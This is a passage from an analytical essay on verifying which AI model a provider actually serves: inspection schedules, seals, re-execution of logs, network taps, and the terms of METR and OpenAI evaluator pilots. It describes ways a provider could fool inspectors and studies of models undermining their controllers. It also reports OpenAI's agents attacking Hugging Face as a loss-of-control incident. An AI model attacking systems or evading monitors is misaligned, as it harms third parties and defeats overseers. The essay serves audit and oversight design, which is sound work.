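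Coverage would usually be lower. If each visit falls at a random point between updates, the next update is seven days away on average, which reduces coverage to 8%. To inspect after every update, an inspector would have to make 26 visits a year instead of four. If the provider updated its software daily, the inspector would have to visit every day.

Even these figures hold only if the provider changes nothing between updates. A dishonest provider that knew the date of the visit could load the approved release the night before and remove it the day after. Unannounced visits would make this riskier for the provider.

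Some findings last longer than others. A finding about the weights remains valid until the provider changes the model, which could be months away if the provider keeps a promise like Anthropic's never to change the weights behind a model ID. Findings about the filters or the router may become outdated at the next update. Updates to the serving software don't affect a finding about the chips, but that finding becomes doubtful as soon as somebody could have reached the machines unobserved.

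A deployment can also have a built-in expiry date. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to approve an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. A short period makes the guarantee easier to prove but leaves less time to prepare the next one. Chips could enforce the deadline through offline licensing, in which a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation that its owner is following the rules.

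With a 14-day licence, the provider in the example would have a strong reason to get release 13 approved in time. But whoever issues the licences could shut down the service, either deliberately or by being slow. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would make abuse harder.

### Keeping the certificate current

One remedy is to have an auditor approve every update. The provider sends release 13 to the auditor before installing it, independent builders confirm its hash, and users' apps accept only releases that the auditor has signed. This requires no travel and, if attestation works, covers the software for all 90 days. But if a review takes five days and the provider waits for it, an urgent security fix arrives five days late. If the provider doesn't wait, users get unreviewed software for five days in every 14, or 36% of the time.

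Approval covers only the changes that the provider submits, but continuous monitoring could catch some of the others. In Cankaya's design, monitoring covers the outside of the building, everyone who enters or leaves the data centre, and the devices they touch while inside. Sensors monitor radio signals and sounds that could carry data out of the servers. These sensors send the inspectors only an alarm, to protect the provider's secrets.

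Tamper-evident devices, such as seals, locked enclosures and cameras, are cheaper than guards. They record that someone has opened a machine, but somebody has to return to check them. If an engineer broke a seal the day after a visit, the break might go unnoticed for 89 days. The inspector could then withdraw the certificate for that period, but that would not help anyone who had already acted on a bad answer. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop the most capable attackers in the near future, and so adds guards or cameras.

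| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each update | Faults in the releases that the provider submits | Secret changes | 26 reviews, for an update every 14 days |
| Continuous monitoring | People reaching machines or moving cables | Changes that engineers make over the network | Guards and sensors all year |
| Tamper-evident devices | Opened machines, at the next visit | Changes that engineers make over the network | Four visits |

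Seals and approvals work well together because they deal with different changes. If the seals are intact, the chips are probably still as the inspector left them. The chips' attestation reports can then show whether an engineer has loaded something the auditor never approved.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

An inspector who has the weights can also check what the machines did while nobody was there. This is called re-execution:

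1. The provider logs every request and answer, with the settings it used, and sends the inspector a hash of each entry at the time.
2. Weeks later, the inspector picks some entries at random.
3. The provider hands them over, and the inspector checks that they match the hashes.
4. The inspector runs the declared model on the same requests, using a separate computer, and compares the answers.

The order matters. If the provider learned the inspector's choices before sending the hashes, it could run the right model on those requests alone.

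The sampling arithmetic is the same as for queries. If the inspector recognises every false entry it checks, about 2,300 reruns give a 90% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its log. Cankaya points out that this number doesn't grow with the amount of computing, so it is the same for a million requests as for a billion. But 0.1% of a billion is a million false answers, and a provider that falsified slightly fewer would have a better chance of escaping detection.

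The comparison has to allow for rounding. Cankaya notes that only one of the settings needed for an exact rerun, the batch size, changes from moment to moment, so the provider would have to add just one whole number to its log for each step. Cankaya has written a program that imitates a chip's rounding on other hardware and demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights. The program is a proof of concept and isn't yet optimised for speed.

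DiFR (2025) is a statistical test that doesn't need an exact match. The inspector feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, which is much faster than generating the answer again one token at a time. The test checks whether the differences are too large to come from ordinary rounding. Cankaya says it can detect quantized weights and any other change that disturbs the numbers at least as much. The inspector still needs the weights, so a customer of a closed model would have to rely on someone else to run the test.

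Even an exact match doesn't prove that the provider used only the declared model. Baker and colleagues describe a provider whose serving code switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. If the inspector reran the logged requests with that code, it would switch models again and every answer would match. Someone therefore also has to read the code, or rerun the requests with independent code that uses only the declared model.

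The provider might also leave requests out of the log. If it sends a tenth of its traffic to model B and logs only the answers from model A, every rerun will succeed. The auditor could check for this by sending some questions from ordinary customer accounts and later asking to see them in the log. If a tenth of the traffic is missing, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 30 such questions will be absent. This check also tests whether users' requests go to the declared machines, which a visit to the data centre can't show.

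Keeping logs of private conversations is itself a risk, and some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept. Baker and colleagues suggest that the provider send the inspector hashes of its data, so that the inspector can choose a small sample without seeing the data. The provider would then store only that sample. Large customers could keep their own records instead. The reruns could be done on an isolated computer that reports only whether each answer passed.

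### Looking for undeclared copies

Inspectors can look for hidden workloads by comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done. For example, a data centre with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the provider declares work that would take 6.5 million chip-hours at maximum efficiency, 700,000 chip-hours are unexplained, equivalent to about 970 chips running all month. Some chips may have been idle, the software may have been inefficient, or the provider may have run something it didn't declare.

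Power meters can help, since a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. But Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. They have no simple way to calculate that share from power readings, and they recommend such methods mainly where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable.

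A copy of a model can fit within that margin. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits in a single server with eight modern AI chips. Those eight chips are 0.08% of the 10,000. This kind of accounting could reveal a second service for millions of people, but it could not reveal a single server for a few favoured customers.

The copy might also be in another building. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, so that nobody could secretly collect thousands of them. They would have to trace chips made before the tracking began retrospectively. They could also study satellite images and suppliers' records. Baker and colleagues consider a provider that hides its data centre underwater. Satellite images would not show it, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it.

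All of this is meant for large operations. The RAND proposals cover thousands of chips working for several months, and exclude smaller users by design. No inspection scheme of this kind can rule out a single stolen or secret copy running somewhere.

### Designs for rivals who don't trust each other

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification. One uses security features in the AI chips themselves, which would sign a record of every job. Two others use devices separate from the chips: network taps, which read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The last three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

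The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Large models take hundreds of people to build, and any of them might notice a false declaration. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. To protect whistleblowers, the company would have to send relevant employees on routine visits to the inspectors' office, so that nobody stood out by going. Relying on whistleblowers would work less well against a small, loyal group, or in a company where AI did most of the work.

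The technical layers need much more research. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. If AI chips turned out to have a flaw that no update could fix, replacing 4 million of them would cost about $120 billion at H100 prices. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors can add them to existing machines. But recording everything that passes a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so taps would have to sample the data or process it as it passed.

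Cankaya's design for MIRI places the taps at the edge of a group of servers, which might contain a few hundred AI chips. This reduces the flow of data through the taps because prompts and answers cross that edge, while most of the model's internal numbers stay inside.

1. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies all the traffic that enters or leaves the group.
2. A simple device hashes the copy and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Another splitter shows the provider the same outgoing signal, so the provider can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
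3. The provider keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
4. The inspectors pick hashes at random. The provider feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room that holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.
5. Each cluster reruns the requests. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree.

The fast chips that do the reruns never receive the provider's claimed answer, so a corrupted chip can't simply repeat it. The two sides don't have to trust each other's electronics, but they do have to trust the splitters, which are simple enough to examine under a microscope, and the guards who stop anyone from running a cable around the splitters.

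If a rerun doesn't match, the settings in the log may have been false, the equipment may have failed, or the provider may have run something else. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but that excusing every fault would let cheaters pass off violations as faults. The two sides would first need to test the system together to learn how often mismatches occur without cheating.

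Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the hardware it monitors costs. He also wants it ready within weeks or months of a decision to deploy it. These are targets, not estimates. Many of the parts can be bought today, but nobody has yet built a hard-wired version of the device that would strip hidden messages out of network traffic, and it is still unclear how to power the sealed room safely.

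Ammann's reply to Dickson relied on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, the secure devices that would sit beside AI chips. Early proposals emphasised a tamper-proof server that would not run anything that broke the agreed rules. Later ones focused more on network taps that check the chips' traffic against what the chips' owner has declared.

A device that read everything an AI chip exchanged with its neighbours would give the strongest evidence. But that traffic reaches terabytes per second and runs through proprietary connections, some of them inside the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware. A device at the edge of each server would be easier to add but would read less of the traffic. The research is at an early stage. Funders granted $4.1 million for it in 2024 and announced a further $2–10 million in 2025 for this general kind of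 hardware.

| Design | Readiness | Time and cost | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Staff interviews and whistleblower schemes could start soon; chips, taps and sensors need research | Up to $120 billion if 4 million insecure chips need replacing | Chip security, the placing of sensors, or employees' willingness to talk |
| MIRI's design | A working draft, with many parts already on sale | Targets of weeks or months, and under 10% of the hardware's cost | Glass splitters, guards, and each side's own computers |
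| FlexHEG | Early research | New hardware for the strongest version | The device, its enclosure, and whoever sets its rules |

Each of these would be excessive for checking a medical chatbot, but they are useful for Dickson's question because they show which parts of an inspection their designers couldn't remove, even after trying hard.

### How much continuous inspection is necessary

Dickson wrote that guarantees about deployed AI would need "intensive, continuous physical inspections". Whether he was right depends on whose sessions the guarantee covers.

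Users can check claims about their own sessions mostly without physical inspection. A user who receives a cryptographic proof that a committed model wrote the answer doesn't need an inspector, although producing the proof takes much more computation than ordinary serving. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time, and earlier systems needed far more. With attestation, the user does depend on the hardware, but reviewers can check the source code and compiler once per release, and the user's app can check the attestation report automatically. For re-execution, the inspector needs a random sample of the log and can choose it months later. Physical visits are then needed mainly to confirm that nobody has altered the machines.

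How closely someone has to watch the machines depends on what the provider would gain by cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the gain. Suppose a company could save $1 million a year by serving a cheaper model and would lose $100 million in business if customers found out. Any chance of detection above 1% should deter it. Seals, four visits a year and a few thousand reruns would probably give a much higher chance than that, but they might not deter a government that wanted a secret military advantage.

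Claims about everyone's sessions are much harder to check than claims about one answer. A single piece of good evidence can establish that an answer came from model A. But proofs of individual answers can't establish that no customer ever gets an answer from an unfiltered copy, because that copy could be on any machine able to run the model. Inspectors would have to account for all the provider's computing and search for computing it hadn't declared. They would also have to keep inspecting, because somebody could start a new copy the day after they left.

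Dickson was largely right about continuous inspection. Although Cankaya tried to avoid inspecting chips in depth and to automate as much as possible, the design still has people or devices watching the doors, cables and perimeter all year. But it doesn't need the full access to hardware designs, toolchains and source code that Dickson expected. The inspectors receive hashes and verdicts, and the weights and conversations never leave the provider's building.

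## Why AI companies may refuse access, and what they have granted

Dickson's argument called for inspections, but he wrote that such access was "not something that frontier AI labs are likely to agree to", and that it would raise new security concerns if they did. He gave no evidence for either claim, and little existed in 2024, because outside evaluators had few formal rights of access. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave a team of outside evaluators desks and laptops, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms show what the companies still want to keep private.

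Anthropic has publicly explained why it withholds some things. Other possible reasons, such as cost and fear of lawsuits, are mostly inferred from the companies' situation.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the provider's filters, and nobody could undo the theft. The copy would also be easy to carry, because even a model with 400 billion weights can fit on a memory card.

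Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe how an outside evaluation could help someone steal a model's weights. An evaluator who works remotely might store login details carelessly or fall for a phishing message, or a foreign intelligence service might break into the evaluator's network. They prefer evaluations at the company's own site, where the company controls access to the weights. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any procedure on the model, including reading its internal numbers, but can't copy the weights.

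Evaluators can also protect their own systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, restricts most logins to approved devices and controls which programs can run on its computers. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

Dickson was right that access adds some risk, but how much it adds depends on how many people already have access. Suppose 1,000 employees can reach a company's internal systems, and each account has a one in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that attackers compromise at least one account is about 9.5%. Adding six evaluators with equally secure accounts would raise it to about 9.6%, and adding six whose accounts were ten times as vulnerable would raise it to about 10.1%.

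This calculation leaves out the danger that a single break-in at an evaluator working with several companies could expose secrets from all of them, which makes such an evaluator an attractive target. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic works in isolation. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

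Giving a small team access on the company's own machines seems to add modest risk. The risk would be much larger if evaluators took copies of the weights away, or if every user who wanted to check a safety proof needed the same access.

### Trade secrets

Companies have been most open about refusing access to protect confidential information. Anthropic doesn't routinely show METR the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Clubic adds that the company regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, and that some information would be useful to malicious actors.

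Shortly before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that disputes over redactions arise because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

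Auditors in other industries can see companies' secrets. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo audits in which auditors can see source code and all the relevant data. External reviews of high-risk medical devices often cover algorithms and training data too. These auditors work under confidentiality agreements that penalize breaches. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably limit how soon an evaluator can move to a competitor.

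A secret architecture is a bigger obstacle to checking a safety proof than to most evaluations. Evaluators can learn a lot about a model's behaviour without knowing how its layers fit together. But a mathematical description of the model has to include the architecture, because the weights alone don't determine what it computes. An evaluator who had everything except the architecture couldn't check whether the model in a proof was the model on the servers, unless the company supplied a hash of the missing part and someone else had confirmed the hash.

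Hidden prompts and safety filters are a milder case. Publishing a filter in full could help people get around it, but an auditor could still read it in confidence.

### Users' conversations

METR can't see customer data at Anthropic. This protects people who have told Claude about their health or their employer's plans, but it also prevents METR from picking real requests from the logs and running them again on the declared model, one of the better ways to check a provider. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped.

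An auditor can avoid much of the privacy problem by asking only for the log entries of its own test accounts, and an isolated computer can rerun real traffic without exposing it to anyone. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to refuse every check on what the servers did, though it is a strong reason to keep evaluators from browsing conversations.

### Cost, updates and lawsuits

Whether cost is a good reason to refuse depends on what the company has to provide. A company could reasonably refuse to prove every answer cryptographically because of the cost, but it would be harder to justify refusing attestation for that reason, and publishing a hash costs almost nothing. Human evaluators also need computing power, equipment and staff time. OpenAI is paying for the computing, devices and workspace in one of its pilots.

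Providers also want to change their software quickly, and waiting for an auditor to approve each update could delay an urgent fix. The provider could instead publish a hash of the new configuration immediately and let the auditor review the configuration afterwards. Users would know the software was unreviewed, and those with strict requirements could stop using it for a few days. Some providers might still dislike this, because customers would learn about every change, including changes made only to save money.

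Legal exposure may be the hardest reason to answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI that November, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator's records of such incidents could become evidence in a future court case, so a company's lawyers might well advise keeping evaluators away from the incidents. Anthropic excludes legally privileged information from METR's access, but this is normal practice and doesn't show that the company limits access because it fears being sued.

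Better records can also help an honest company, because a signed attestation could disprove a customer's claim that it had secretly substituted a cheaper model. The records are valuable to users partly because they would be damaging to a dishonest company.

### What remains if the auditor sees only hashes and proofs

Several of these objections are weaker if the company doesn't have to show anyone the weights or conversations:

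| Reason for refusing | Published hash | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Gone | Gone | Gone, if the software making the proofs doesn't leak |
| Trade secrets | Mostly gone | Remains for the software, which someone has to review | Usually remains for the architecture |
| Users' privacy | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Cost | Almost none | A few per cent on suitable hardware | Very high |
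| Freedom to update | Each change becomes visible | Each change becomes visible | Each new set of weights needs a new commitment |
| Legal exposure | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Zero-knowledge proofs hide a model's weights but usually reveal its architecture, including the number and type of layers, because the program that checks a proof normally has to know which sequence of operations the proof is about. A company that hesitates to show its architecture to six METR employees is unlikely to publish it for every customer. It could let a few auditors check the proofs under confidentiality agreements, but then most users would have to rely on the auditors.

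Signing specific claims about its models could even increase a company's legal exposure. A signed statement that a particular answer came from weights with the hash c27d… is easier to disprove than a vague statement that customers get "our best model."

These methods establish only which model is running, so someone still needs deeper access to test or verify its safety. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking a hash or signature before an evaluation begins, so nobody can submit a simpler or "sanitized" model for testing. Then only the evaluators need deep access, because users can identify the tested model by its hash.

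### Published hashes, recorded tests and weights in escrow

A proposal from 2026 combines several of these ideas. It compares today's AI models with operating systems, where the usual practice is to identify each component by its hash, and objects that two models sold under the same version number on different days might not be the same. It has three steps:

1. The developer puts a hash of each released model in its ID. Someone with a copy of the model can then rerun a request exactly and compare the answers.
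2. The developer runs the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. The results go into the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.
3. The developer puts an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, which means that a third party holds it under agreed conditions. The copy becomes public on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once publicly available models are already more capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks.

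Suppose a user saves an answer in January 2027 from a model whose ID contains c27d…, together with the prompt and settings. In 2029 the escrow agent releases the model. Anyone can then hash the released files, check that the hash matches the ID, and rerun the prompt with the same settings on the same type of hardware. If the answers differ, the provider will have to explain why. A provider that expects this check has a reason to be honest in 2027, before anyone can perform it.

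The delay is a serious weakness for someone who needs to know today whether to follow medical advice. The proposal suggests using zero-knowledge proofs in the meantime, which brings back their computational overhead. Until the release, the hash in the ID records only what the provider claims. The escrow would also have to cover the hidden prompt and the serving software, or nobody could reproduce the answer exactly.

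Escrow would also create another copy of the weights for someone to steal. The developer could encrypt the copy and divide the key among several organisations, so that no single one could open it. The release condition could also cause disputes, because the developer has a commercial interest in finding some risk on which public models haven't yet caught up. The recorded tests are easier to accept, since they don't require the company to let outsiders hold the weights or to give them up later.

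### How outside evaluators got in

Evaluators used to have much less access. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. ARC said it would still need to test the final deployed version, and do its own fine-tuning, before it could reliably judge that version's risks. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes this statement and adds that METR still had no formal access arrangements with any company. ARC faced the problem that worries Dickson's user, that the model someone examined may not be the one that answers customers.

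By 2025 Anthropic was sharing more. METR (2025) reviewed the company's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, and received the unredacted text, an internal critique, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it also assessed whether the redactions were justified. METR (2026) sets out four criteria for this. Readers could at least learn whether an outsider who had read the hidden passages agreed with hiding them.

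On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

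Anthropic is developing two lower tiers for other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and be able to publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

### OpenAI's four pilots

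OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Under them, Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the people or systems controlling them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

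Three of the arrangements have published enough detail to compare:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as the risk teams see them | Announced in October 2026 | No customer data, privileged legal information or, routinely, model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Four months, with six people | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
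| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI hasn't yet provided the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

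The publication rules also give OpenAI some control over the evidence. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to publicly explain its working conditions is an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

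In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which allow time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible if attackers would learn about an open security hole from an early report, but it should have a limit, or a company could postpone an embarrassing finding indefinitely.

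Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI's description of the access includes source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, which is more than a company determined to refuse would have offered. But OpenAI also kept the right to decide what each evaluator needs.

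Dickson's prediction has held for the full access he described, but he was too pessimistic in expecting refusal more broadly. Anthropic gives outsiders wide access but routinely withholds the architecture, which is part of the design. OpenAI gives some evaluators source code for particular tasks, but its published list of what they may see doesn't mention chips or compilers.

Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire will study how models behave and how OpenAI tests and monitors them. No announced task includes confirming that the model under study is the one that answers customers, which is the check a remote user most needs. METR's access at Anthropic might be broad enough to investigate this, but Anthropic describes METR's work as assessing risks, incidents and company practices.

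Adding the check would be fairly simple. Transluce is allowed to publish results about released models, so it could record the hash of each model it tests at OpenAI. It could then send the same prompts from ordinary accounts and compare the answers statistically. If OpenAI's Private Inference service included a hash of the weights in its attestation reports, business customers could compare it with the hash Transluce recorded.

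### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes. The accord dates from 29 September 2026 and is voluntary. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", so at least one company has begun to act on that commitment.

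A safety control might be a rule about who can start a training run, or a system that monitors agents for attempts to escape. An auditor could confirm that such controls work without learning which model answered a particular customer. The word "controls" could include the router and the process for releasing new models, but companies don't have to interpret it that way.

### Audits that companies can't decline

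Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block models that pose unacceptable risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft in the United States.

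The comparison may be more useful for binding than he intended. The aviation agency approves the design of a new type of aircraft, but each aircraft also needs its own certificate, which it can get only if it conforms to the approved design. Testing an AI model before release corresponds to approving the design, but a user of a hosted model also needs the equivalent of the individual aircraft's certificate.

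Anthropic also backed Illinois's SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit of serving software that changes every few weeks would soon be out of date. Findings about company procedures would last longer, but a user would learn less from them about any one answer. Annual audits would help remote users most if auditors also checked how the company records and approves changes between audits, and tested a sample of those records.

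The European Commission has stronger powers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance when documents don't provide enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

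This power is the clearest exception to Dickson's prediction, because it doesn't depend on a company's agreement. But the Commission decides when to use it, and the Act doesn't set a regular schedule of inspections. Ansari also points out that the Act identifies the riskiest models by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training, and that this threshold doesn't account for what happens when the model answers requests.

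What the Commission could learn about the served model would depend on the type of access it requested. Its experts would face the same limits as any other outside tester if they had only API access. With the source code, they could look for a routing rule that treated testers differently from customers, but they would still need evidence that the servers were running that code. The Commission has the legal authority to request much of what a binding requires, but Article 92 does not require it to carry out that check.

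### Relying on an auditor

A remote user who can't inspect anything gains a lot from a good auditor. The auditor can read logs, interview engineers, and compare the company's public claims with its internal records. But the user has to rely on the auditor to find problems and report them.

An auditor that detects a substituted model with probability 0.8, and clearly reports what it detects with probability 0.9, would expose 72% of substitutions and leave 28% hidden. Two such auditors would leave about 8% hidden if their mistakes were independent. The second would add much less if the company withheld the same logs from both, or chose both because they were easy to work with.

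Even skilled auditors can run out of time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes team member Ryan Greenblatt saying that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

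Anthropic compares its METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because those banks get whole teams of examiners and follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He may be right about auditing everything the company does, but six people could check a narrow claim, such as whether a model's hash in the test records matches its hash on a sample of servers.

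Bank examiners also work for the state, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI must approve its embedded staff. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's task resembles contract work. Declining suggests some independence, but Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it isn't in the best position to reassure the public.

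An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also worry about losing access if it is too critical. The rights to publish without approval and to say what the company withheld reduce this danger, but neither guarantees that the company will invite the evaluator back. Legal rights of access, such as the Commission's, don't have this problem, though a regulator may have fewer people who understand the systems.

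Anyone can recheck a proof certificate without asking permission, but readers of an auditor's statement about a secret model can't repeat the inspection. They can still examine the auditor's methods, reputation and funding.

The auditor can still give users something to check by signing a dated statement with the hash of the weights it examined. If METR did this and the same hash appeared in a server's attestation report, users would have to trust METR about what it found in the model and the chip maker about what the server had loaded, but METR wouldn't need to monitor the server after the audit.
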